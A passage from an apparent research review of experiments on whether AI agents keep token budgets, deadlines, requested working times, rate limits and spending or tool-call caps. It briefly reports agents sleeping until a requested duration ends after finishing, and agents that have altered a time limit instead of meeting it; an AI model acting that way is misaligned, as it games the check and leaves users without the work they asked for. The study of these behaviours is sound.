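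Nabi and colleagues tested a countdown in a smaller comparison under the enforced cap. On every turn, the harness added a line such as "Budget remaining: 900 of 1,532 tokens". Agents solved 58.0% of tasks with this countdown and 58.7% with a neutral line about a log entry. They did no better when the prompt told them to plan their work and stay within the budget (56.5%), or warned that going over would end the attempt (54.3%). Each variant had only 138 runs, enough to rule out a large benefit but not a moderate one. Because the cap was enforced in every variant, the comparison also doesn't show whether a countdown or a direct order would make an agent obey an unenforced budget.

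The tasks were short and the models small by current standards. Nabi and colleagues had planned to run the main test on a frontier model working on whole software repositories, but they had no money for cloud computing. A stronger model might well be more responsive to the budget.

### Asking an agent what it still needs

Lin and colleagues measured budget awareness separately from obedience. Their method, which they call rollout-replay, has four steps:

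1. The agent works through a task with no budget in force, while the harness records every turn and its cost.
2. The researchers cut the recording off after each turn except the last. They show the same model the conversation up to that point, with a summary of what it has used.
3. The model gives an interval for what it still needs, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the task can't be finished within a stated total.
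4. The researchers compare the answer with what the recorded run went on to use.

Because the prompt gives the usage so far, a wrong answer points to an error in projecting future usage rather than in tracking past usage. Asking afterwards also keeps the tokens spent on estimating out of the task's total.

For runs that succeeded, an interval that misses the true figure scores zero. One that contains it scores

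1 − (width of the interval ÷ amount still needed)

with a minimum of zero. If the run went on to use 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. An estimate of 600 to 900 scores nothing, and neither does the safe but useless 500 to 1,500.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, all since superseded, in four environments. Three of these had token budgets: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; Search-R1, which poses questions that may take several searches; and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in software repositories. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates an electronics distributor with budgets for money, time and storage space. The results on SWE-bench show how loosely the different abilities go together:

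| Model | Bugs fixed | Intervals containing the true figure | Tokens that early stopping would save on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

GPT-5.2 Instant fixed fewer bugs than Opus but gave better intervals. Across all environments, task success and estimation quality had a correlation of only about 0.35. The best result was Gemini's in Warehouse, where about half its intervals contained the true figure.

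In all 20 combinations of model and environment, estimates were more often too low than too high, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models inspected a software repository and predicted, before starting work, how many tokens a repair would take. Here too, every model tended to guess too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

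Some of this error is unavoidable. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Lin and colleagues score each estimate against a single recorded run, so a model that gave an interval wide enough to cover this variation would lose points for its width. But random variation between runs can't explain why the estimates are consistently low.

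Lin and colleagues compared the models' Warehouse estimates with a formula that assumes spending continues at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted the use of storage space better than the formula did, but for money the formula was often just as good. A harness could compute the formula's projection and pass it to the agent.

### Early stopping and training

Even a poor estimate can be useful for deciding when to stop a run. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having the harness end each recorded run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

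The savings came mainly from longer tasks. In Search-R1, where most runs lasted only a few turns, four of the five models would have saved almost nothing. In Warehouse the savings were 42 to 91%, but the researchers had set the targets so that half the cases were impossible, which is probably a higher share than a real business would face. The SWE-bench figures are more informative, because no model called a successful run impossible in any of the 512 estimates Lin and colleagues collected there. An "impossible" on a coding task is therefore worth taking seriously, although many runs that go on to fail never produce one.

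Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to make these estimates for Sokoban. They first fine-tuned it on examples with the correct answer attached, which raised its accuracy at telling feasible from impossible cases from 25.5% to about 90%. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because half the test cases were impossible, so guessing would have scored 50%. The starting score of 25.5% suggests that many of the model's answers before fine-tuning were not in the required format.

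Estimating the amount was harder. The untrained model's intervals contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewarded narrow intervals that contained the true figure, raised this to 47% in the best-balanced version. The midpoint of that version's intervals was typically off by 28%. Training on very wide intervals raised coverage to around 90% or more, but those intervals extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure in a task with a total budget of 2,500. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning failed in all three attempts. In two, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, and in the third it gave single numbers instead of intervals.

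The skill didn't carry over well to other tasks. Models trained on one environment kept only 17 to 36% of their score when tested on another. They seem to have learned the answer format and the typical token use of one kind of task, rather than a general sense of how much work remains. Better estimates also don't guarantee better compliance. The harness stopped the runs in these experiments, so agents never had to act on their own estimates.

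### Shorter reasoning on request

Stated budgets look more effective when a model only answers a question. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to solve mathematics problems step by step within a token budget that the model had estimated beforehand. Its average answer shrank from 461 tokens to 149, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%.

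A token budget can shorten an answer without keeping it within the limit. On one problem that normally took 258 tokens, a model told to use fewer than 50 used 86. When Han and colleagues lowered the limit to 10, it used 157. They call this effect token elasticity. Below some feasible level, a smaller budget leads to a longer answer, apparently because the model stops shortening its answers to fit.

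Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on two Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Verma gave them school-level mathematics problems and instructed them in the prompt to keep their reasoning under a given number of tokens.

| Tokens requested | Average used, Qwen3 8B | Average used, Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
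| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

The 8B model exceeded a 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems and a 1,024-token budget on 15.7%. Verma concludes that the stated budget failed to control the length of the reasoning. It clearly didn't guarantee a limit, but lowering it from 1,024 to 256 tokens shortened the 8B model's reasoning by 41% and barely changed accuracy.

Token limits have less effect on harder work. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, told seven open models to use at most 8,000 tokens reasoning about programming problems. The share of responses that exceeded the limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo 3 7B, but it hardly changed for most of the others and rose for one. Many of the longest responses could not have been shortened by any instruction, because the model was stuck repeating the same passage. This happened in 94% of the responses that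 used all 32,000 available tokens without reaching an answer.

Forcing the model to stop worked better. When a model reached a set number of reasoning tokens, Twist and colleagues inserted the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model then wrote its answer. This raised the share of problems solved by almost 20 percentage points for the model that gained most.

A token limit entered as a setting instead of in the prompt may not be firm either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes tests that set ceilings on reasoning tokens through a service that relays requests to several companies' models. With a ceiling of 1,024, 79% of calls to the reasoning model R1 and 52% of calls to Qwen3 exceeded it. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens whether the ceiling was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192, because the service converted all three into the same general level of effort. Researchers studying whether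 models obey numerical limits therefore have to check first that the number reached the model.

### Why agents respond less

Han and colleagues measured the length of answers, while the main comparison in the program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues measured how many tasks agents solved under an enforced cap. The results conflict less directly than they may seem to, because an agent could become more concise without solving more tasks. But the program-repair experiment also measured length in runs where the budget was stated but not enforced, and there the budget affected length much less than in the mathematics tests. Several differences between the two settings probably contribute to this gap.

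The most important is what the budget counts. In a single answer, the model writes nearly all the tokens that count towards the limit and can save some by leaving out explanation. An agent's harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the same text counts again and again. Suppose a repair task starts with a 200-token prompt, each attempt takes 150 tokens and each test report takes 20:

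| Attempt | Tokens read | Tokens written | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| 2 | 370 | 150 | 870 |
| 3 | 540 | 150 | 1,560 |

The third attempt breaks the 1,532-token budget, although the model has written only 450 tokens. The gap between tokens read and tokens written is far greater on real repositories. Bai and colleagues found that text the model had already read made up the largest part of the cost at every stage, even though providers charge much less for it. Writing tersely therefore saves few tokens, and an agent has to open fewer files and take fewer steps to save more.

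An agent also has less unnecessary output to cut. The steady accuracy in Verma's test suggests that much of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem is padding. But an agent whose program still fails its tests can succeed only by trying again, and a model trained to solve problems will tend to do so. The repair harness also prompted the model for another attempt after each failure, whereas a single answer ends on its own.

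A running count helped in one experiment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, told web-search agents after every step how many tool calls they had used and how many were left, and gave them advice on how to use them. On a set of difficult research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. The experiment had no placebo, so some of this small gain may come simply from the added text.

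The search agents were allowed 100 searches per question but used about 14 on average before giving up or settling for an answer. A reminder that plenty remained could prompt them to keep looking. By contrast, the repair agents that failed under the cap had already reached it, and they could learn only from the countdown that they were about to be stopped.

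## Experiments on deadlines, working time and rate limits

Time passes while an agent reasons, while a tool runs and while its request waits at a busy server. Unlike the price of a purchase, which is on the receipt, this time doesn't appear in the conversation unless some software records it there. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. How well an agent keeps to a deadline therefore depends a good deal on how it learns the time.

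### Where an agent gets the time

An agent usually gets the time from its harness, which can put a timestamp on each message, give the agent a clock to call, or report the time left at every turn. In the mathematics tests in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the prompt gives the start time, the deadline and a command that prints the current time. Agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) have a tool for tracking their time budget, and the harness stops them when the budget runs out.

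A tool that reports the time left helps only if the agent uses it. When *Timely Machine* (2026) cut time budgets by a quarter, models such as Qwen3 8B failed to adapt and ran out of time. DeepSeek-V3.2 made better use of this tool, while GPT-5.1 tended to answer in a single round of reasoning.

Even an agent that knows the time doesn't control how fast it runs. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran Qwen3 8B on one graphics processor and allowed 45 seconds for each answer. With 8 requests arriving at once, 79.2% of the answers that included reasoning were valid and on time. With 56 requests, only 1.4% were. The answers had barely grown, from 1,359 tokens on average to 1,430, but each one came out at about half the speed. Roughly, an answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds only if

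n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

where t₀ is the wait for the first token and r is the speed in tokens per second. With the average figures from the experiment, the longest answer that fits is

- 8 requests: 35.8 × (45 − 2.1) ≈ 1,540 tokens
- 56 requests: 17.4 × (45 − 10.0) ≈ 610 tokens

By the same figures, a 1,000-token answer would take about 30 seconds on the quiet server and 67 on the busy one, so a missed deadline may be caused by server load rather than the model's behavior.

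### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tests how agents behave as a deadline approaches. Two agents, a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiate terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation and start date. Each has a private table of the points each outcome is worth, and some trades benefit both sides. At each turn, an agent writes a message and makes a formal offer, which the other can accept, counter or walk away from.

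The two agents have 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the harness counts each message as taking the time needed to say it at 150 words per minute. Both agents know this rule, but they have no clock. The harness ends the negotiation when the time is up, so the agents can't break the deadline. The experiment therefore measures whether they adapt to the limit rather than whether they obey it.

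The main tests paired two copies of the GPT-5.1 version that then powered ChatGPT, with 100 negotiations for each setting.

| Limit | What the agents can see | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 turns | The conversation so far, so they can count turns | 98–100% |
| 240 to 360 seconds | The time limit, stated once | 4% |
| 240 to 360 seconds | The time limit, plus the time left at every turn | 32% |

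The agents could reach a deal quickly, as they did 99% of the time when the limit was five turns. But under a time limit stated only once, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average and nearly always ran out of time.

First offers were worth almost the same with and without the countdown, but agents that could see the time remaining were more willing to accept an offer. The share of offers accepted rose from 0.6% without the countdown to 4.5% with it.

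The two timed conditions share the same roles, payoffs, rules and deadlines, so the difference between 4% and 32% isolates the effect of adding a line such as "137 seconds left". However, that line both gives the agent the time left and reminds it that there is a deadline. The comparison with turn limits is looser, because a long message uses up no more of a turn limit than a short one and the agent has no elapsed time to estimate. Sehgal and colleagues therefore treat it as evidence that the agents can negotiate under a tight limit, not as a measure of how much the clock alone hurts their performance.

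### Reminders, urgency and self-tracking

Sehgal and colleagues ran two further tests in May 2026 to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the reminder. In one, they repeated the original time limit at every turn without giving the time left. In the other, they told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move, still without a clock. Results had drifted since the first experiment, so each test had its own baselines. The figures are the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

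| Test | Model | Limit stated once | Time left shown | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit repeated every turn | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 47.3 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 2.3 | 23.0 | 6.7 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19.0 | 28.0 | 16.3 |
| Agent told to track time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

Repeating the limit helped much less than showing the time left, so the countdown does more than remind the model of the limit. But GPT-5.1 did even better when it was told to estimate the time on its own. It evidently could make a useful estimate but hadn't done so unprompted, unless the instruction helped mainly by drawing attention to the deadline.

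Another test gives some support to that second reading. GPT-5.1 received the message "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" at every turn, with no figure, and closed more deals than it did with the countdown. This model had to turn the number of seconds left into a decision, not just know it, and a direct instruction to hurry was more effective at prompting that decision. However, an agent that hurries from the first turn isn't really keeping track of a limit, and it could stop much too early on a task where extra time improves the result.

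A countdown helps most when the deadline is tight but still feasible. Without the simulated speaking time, it raised the share of pairs that reached a deal from 0% to 3% at 15 seconds, from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds and from 83% to 96% at 60 seconds. At 120 seconds or more, nearly every pair reached a deal with or without the countdown. Unlike the program-repair agents that Nabi and colleagues tested, a negotiator with ten seconds left can finish quickly by accepting the current offer.

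The benefit of the countdown varied widely across models. Sehgal and colleagues tested ten model configurations, all since superseded, and the improvement was statistically reliable in five. GPT-4.1 closed 44.7% of deals without the countdown and 72.0% with it. Qwen3 8B with its reasoning switched off closed about 31% either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed hardly any deals, so its results are weak evidence of how well it tracks time. In a second, harder negotiation, GPT-5.1 never closed more than 5% of deals within the time limit, even with the countdown.

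### Reasoning that arrives too late

Some models used up the time by reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message and closed no deals without the countdown. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 and sent only two or three messages per negotiation.

Barazandeh and colleagues measured how a deadline affects answers that need this kind of thought. In their simulated laboratory, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts or rejects a sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses a point, and rejecting a sample scores zero, minus a tiny handling charge. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

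The researchers collected 1,200 decisions under prompts that allowed 60 seconds, then calculated how many would have met a 2.1-second deadline. Without reasoning, 96% would have met it. With reasoning available, 45% would have, and in nearly all of those the model had chosen not to reason. The late answers were worth 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for those on time.

This matters for how researchers score deadlines. Suppose they measure punctuality and quality separately and multiply them:

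0.4525 (share on time) × 0.1605 (average value of all answers) = 0.073

The value that actually arrived in time was

0.4525 (share on time) × 0.0509 (average value of on-time answers) = 0.023

The first calculation gives three times the true figure because it assumes the quick answers are as good as the slow ones. When it compares only similar decisions, it gives about twice the true figure.

The prompt in that analysis didn't mention the 2.1-second deadline, so the model's late answers didn't violate an instruction. In a separate experiment, the prompt gave the cutoff as a time on the simulated process clock, and 45.5% of the reasoning answers still missed it. For both Haiku with reasoning and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, stating the real deadline in the prompt instead of allowing 60 seconds changed the value delivered by at most 0.02 points, though effects of up to about 0.05 points can't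 be ruled out. These results give little evidence that the models shorten their reasoning to fit a deadline of a few seconds.

### Working for as long as requested

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied a different kind of time instruction, in which the user asks the agent to keep working for a set period. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to building software and training other models. Each agent attempted each task three times with different requested durations, each typically four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks, the requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

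The prompt told the agent to work on the task "for a full" period, and the agent had access to a clock in every run. The request wasn't enforced, and the only cutoff was a hidden one at twice the longest period requested for that task. Of the 1,991 runs in the main results, 41 reached it. The official timer ran outside the agent's workspace so that the agent couldn't change it, which is a sensible precaution because agents have sometimes altered a time limit instead of meeting it.

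The request is a target, and "a full hour" might reasonably mean at least an hour, so running over isn't the same as breaking a cap. The researchers counted a run as on time if it came within 5% of the request. They also calculated a typical error factor:

error factor = exp(average of |ln(time worked ÷ time requested)|)

On this measure, working for 30 minutes and working for two hours both miss a one-hour request by a factor of 2. The last column below compares runs of the same task.

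| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error factor | Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Codex is OpenAI's coding harness, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. When the researchers swapped harnesses on 34 of the tasks, the large gap between Astra and Fable remained, so it comes mainly from the models.

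Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It adjusted to the requested time much more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

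Fable could overrun a time limit even when it had a clock. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard exam question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the time. It then started counting from that check and answered after 15 minutes. Fable can't call a clock while it is reasoning, so a long first stretch of reasoning can use up a short limit before the model can check the time.

The shortest requests come closest to testing a cap such as "finish in twenty minutes", and even the best agent, Astra, tended to run over on them. It was late on 167 of 222, typically by only about 15%. The experiment didn't tell agents that they had to finish by a certain time, and an agent told this might well aim to finish a little earlier.

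### Being on time without working

An agent can meet a time target by waiting. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks that required tools. Near the end, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job in 11 runs, and checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then told the computer to sleep until the time was up. On an exam question, Fable had the answer after about 20 seconds but kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

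An agent that sleeps until the time is up meets the numerical requirement but ignores the instruction to work. It is hard to say how much this hurt the user's results, because more time seldom improved them. The longest request was typically 16 times as long as the shortest, yet scores were the same on both for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose with the longer request for about a quarter. On one computer-use task, however, Fable scored 36% when it stopped early on a 15-minute request and 100% on a 60-minute one.

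These figures come from three models, with one run for each task and duration and a single wording of the request. All the agents used their highest reasoning setting, which probably makes very short durations harder to meet than on a faster setting.

### Predicting and recalling running time

To plan around a deadline, an agent has to predict how long the work will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent for a forecast in minutes, then timed a separate run of the same task with no time instruction.

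| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 |

Astra followed requests closely but forecast poorly, so these are evidently different skills. An agent can work for an hour by checking the clock until the hour is up, even if it has no idea how long the task would naturally take.

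These agents usually overestimated the time they would need, whereas Lin and colleagues found that agents usually underestimate the tokens they still need. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the two experiments used different models and tasks, and Lin and colleagues asked for estimates partway through a run rather than before it. For someone setting a deadline, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but it could lead an agent to refuse or cut short a job that it had time to finish.

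Agents estimate elapsed time better after a run has finished, as long as the record contains clues. The researchers took 23 finished runs and asked each agent how long it had taken. When Sol could see its normal session, with timestamps in logs and the durations of tool calls, its estimates were typically within 7%. When the researchers removed those clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from exam questions, which leave little visible activity to judge by. On the other tasks, the typical error without clues was a factor of between 1.4 and 2.0.

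So an agent estimates elapsed time largely from the transcript. If a summary replaces old messages during a long run and leaves out their timestamps, the agent loses most of its evidence of how much time has passed.

### Time that passes between messages

Time also passes while an agent waits for its user. If the user returns after an hour, the agent should recheck a share price it looked up earlier, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents make this distinction. The researchers wrote conversations for 76 situations, varied the gap before the user's last question, and asked people whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. They kept the 3,016 cases on which people largely agreed.

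Their score averages two success rates:

score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which the model called a tool + share of "answer now" cases in which it didn't)

Random guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the models could not tell how much time had passed, so even the best of the 18 scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

For most models, adding timestamps led to more tool calls in both kinds of case, including those where the old information was still good. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they judge the age of information partly by the number of turns. The Qwen3 models seldom mentioned time in their written reasoning, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, even though every message began with one.

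A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the other models.

No agent in this study had a limit to follow, and the models are now old. Still, the results suggest that a harness can't rely on timestamps alone to help an agent meet a deadline. If the limit is twenty minutes, the harness can state the minutes remaining so that the model doesn't have to notice two timestamps and subtract them. Even that may not be enough, because scores improved little when Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time directly.

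### Rate limits

A rate limit, such as "no more than ten requests a minute", requires both a count and a clock. The agent has to know how many requests it has made in the past 60 seconds, so it needs the time of each one. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for agents that handles this with a sliding window. The scheduler records when each request goes out. Once the number in the window reaches the limit, it holds the next request until the oldest one drops out:

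wait = time of oldest request in the window + 60 seconds − current time

Suppose the limit is three requests a minute and the agent has made requests at 0, 10 and 50 seconds. If it is ready to make another at 55 seconds, it must wait 5 seconds, until the first request is a minute old. "A minute" could also be read more loosely as a minute on the clock. The agent could then make three requests at the end of one minute and three at the start of the next, for a total of six within a few seconds.

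The agent also needs a tool that lets it wait, because a model can't pause itself. The agents that slept through the end of their working time show that current models can use such a tool, and under a rate limit, waiting would be the right thing to do.

There is little direct evidence on whether agents keep such limits. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) found that agents did not measurably limit themselves in response to a server's request to slow down.

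Web requests offer some indirect evidence. A website under strain can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how many seconds a program should wait before trying again. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) built test sites that returned errors with a ten-second Retry-After, then directed the AI search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to them. None of the services waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI's service retried too soon after a "temporarily unavailable" error and didn't retry after a "too many requests" error. Anthropic's service didn't retry after either. xAI's service sent several overlapping requests, as it did for ordinary pages, where it sent a median of six per question.

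A program that gives up still respects the site's request, because it doesn't return too early. The companies' page-fetching software receives the header, and the model may never see it, so these results don't show a language model disobeying an instruction. Chen and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the header reached each company's software intact.

A direct test would state a rate limit in the agent's instructions without enforcing it, and record the time of every request. The limit would have to be lower than the rate at which the agent would otherwise send requests. An agent that makes one request every six seconds, for example, already stays within ten a minute, though it could exceed that limit in a single step if its harness let it send twelve requests in parallel. Running the test with and without a clock, and with several limits, would show whether an agent that fails has lost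 count, lost track of time or never tried to slow down.

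## Benchmarks for spending caps and tool-call limits

A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks that researchers can use to test different models in the same way. Several recent benchmarks include limits on money or tool calls, and they cover many more models than most of the experiments on tokens and time. But most score these limits together with many other requirements, so it is hard to tell from their overall scores how often agents break a numerical limit.

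### How a checker scores a limit

A deterministic checker is an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule to the record of a run, so it always reaches the same verdict on the same record. In the tool-use benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the checker for a limit on a particular tool works in four steps:

1. Before the run, it loads the maximum number of calls for each tool.
2. After each of the model's turns, it adds the new calls to each tool's count.
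3. It compares each count with the maximum.
4. If a count is too high, it records a violation and sends the model a message giving both figures.

Spending caps take more work to check. In the shopping benchmark by Li and colleagues, the agent recommends a basket in a written answer but doesn't buy anything. A language model extracts the items, quantities and coupons from that answer, and a program recomputes the final payment from catalogue prices and compares it with the budget. The comparison is deterministic, but the extraction could occasionally go wrong.

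Benchmark designers also have to decide what counts towards the limit. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives an agent one allowance of actions to spread over a set of problems. It counts only actions that do some of the computation, not routine file operations. An agent could keep to a limit of 20 actions under this rule but exceed it if every command counted.

Limits and the programs that check them can contain mistakes. Ye and colleagues had a language model write both, then asked computer science students to review everything. The students changed 44 of the 200 tasks and 54 of the checking programs. One task had allowed only one tool call for a question that needed two.

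### One score for many constraints

Each task in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues has 4 to 12 types of constraint, with an average of 7. In one example, the agent must follow a chain of clues with 13 tools to find out whether a monument is older than the telephone. It may take at most 20 rounds and call one of the tools at most once. It must also call that tool before another one and end its answer with a period. The strictest score, the perfect solve rate, is the share of tasks in which the agent answers every part correctly and never breaks a constraint.

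None of the nine models exceeded 20% on this score. That doesn't mean that agents break numerical limits 80% of the time. Imagine an agent that keeps each of seven constraints in 90% of runs, independently, and solves 40% of the tasks. Its perfect solve rate would be

0.40 × 0.90⁷ ≈ 0.19

and 52% of its runs would contain at least one violation. The results of Ye and colleagues look much like this, since every model broke some constraint in more than half of its runs. Yet the imaginary agent breaks any particular limit only 10% of the time. The real rates surely differ from one constraint to another, but the combined score can't reveal them.

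In the shopping benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched off met the budget in 82.5% of tasks, one of the better results, but succeeded overall in only 11.3%. This was mainly because overall success also requires a clear, well-explained answer, and only 19.6% of its answers met that requirement.

### Limits on tool calls

Among the limits on rounds and calls, the models most often broke the one on total tool calls. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards a model for eventually finishing a task by trial and error and seldom penalizes extra calls. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

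Conflicting instructions may also contribute to violations. In the monument example, the system prompt and the user's message both tell the agent to keep retrying when a call fails rather than abandon the task. If the one permitted call to the restricted tool fails, the agent can't follow both this instruction and the limit unless another tool can do the same job. In some violations, the agent may therefore have noticed the limit but given priority to the instruction to keep retrying.

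When an agent broke a constraint, the checker returned a description of the error, and the agent could try again. The table compares tasks solved without a violation with tasks solved after the agent corrected its violations. The figures are averages over three runs in the benchmark's thinking mode, in which the models reason before they act.

| Model | Solved with no violation | Solved, counting corrected violations |
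|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus corrected a much larger share of its violations. Opus corrected 65%, the highest share of any model tested, while o3 corrected only 19%.

These correction rates cover violations of every kind of constraint, including badly formatted answers and missing parameters, which an agent can fix by trying again. After an extra tool call, an agent can only avoid making more, and in this benchmark the harness has already ignored the extra one. With real purchases, feedback after the violation would come too late unless the harness had blocked the payment.

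When GPT-5.1 reasoned before acting, it broke the limits on particular tools less often but the limit on total calls much more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of the scarce tools more carefully but also explored more, which used up the overall allowance. An operator who tested only one of the two limits could easily misjudge whether reasoning helps.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in this benchmark are all out of date, and newer models may well do better. The results are more useful for identifying which limits agents have trouble following than for estimating how often a current agent would break one.

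### Caps, ranges and targets

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on spending limits because they report budget compliance separately from other results. Each of their 291 tasks asks for several items that belong together, such as the parts of a computer or a meal for a group. The agent searches a frozen catalogue of more than 4 million products, has a calculator, and receives five or six coupons. It is not blocked from recommending a basket that exceeds the budget.

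To make sure that every budget was achievable, the researchers first had another agent find a suitable basket, and calculated its price p with the best coupons and delivery included. They then set a margin around that price:

margin = the larger of 0.15 × p and 5 yuan

The bounds are set 15% below and above the basket's cost, then rounded outward to natural-looking figures. For a basket costing 298.14 yuan, the margin is 44.72 yuan, and the rounded bounds are 250 and 350 yuan. The 15% comes from a survey of 35 people, who were typically willing to accept a price 17% below or 13% above a figure described as "about" that amount.

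Each task then received one of three wordings, chosen at random. The percentages are averages over all 22 configurations (11 models, each with reasoning on and off).

| Wording for the 298-yuan basket | Payments that pass | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| At most 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 85% |
| Between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 87% |
| Around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 49% |

The last two rows are the most informative because answers to range and target requests have to pass the same test. A target request doesn't mention the lower bound but is no harder arithmetically, and 36% of the answers to "around" requests fell below that bound. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat "around 300" as a maximum. Because wordings were assigned at random, harder tasks are unlikely to explain such a large gap, although no task appeared with more than one wording.

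Whether this underspending is a failure depends on what the user wants. Li and colleagues argue that a much cheaper basket implies lower-quality products or a less complete set than the user had in mind. But their requests also ask the agent to make the best use of its coupons, which may encourage it to save money generally. Someone who asks for dinner at around 300 yuan might be pleased to get a good one for 240. If the user does want a minimum, it helps to state it, since agents evidently respond to explicit lower bounds.

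For caps, the violation rate was at most about 15%. A few of the failures may be answers without a usable basket, but only 84 of all 6,402 answers lacked one. The compliance rate doesn't measure how far answers went over the cap.

The caps were also fairly generous, at least 15% above the price of a basket the researchers knew was available. No agent did the same task without a budget, so some baskets may have complied by chance. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem by pricing each action and varying the budget across the points where a different tool becomes affordable, to test whether the agent's choice of tool changes.

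### Reasoning, coupons and the final payment

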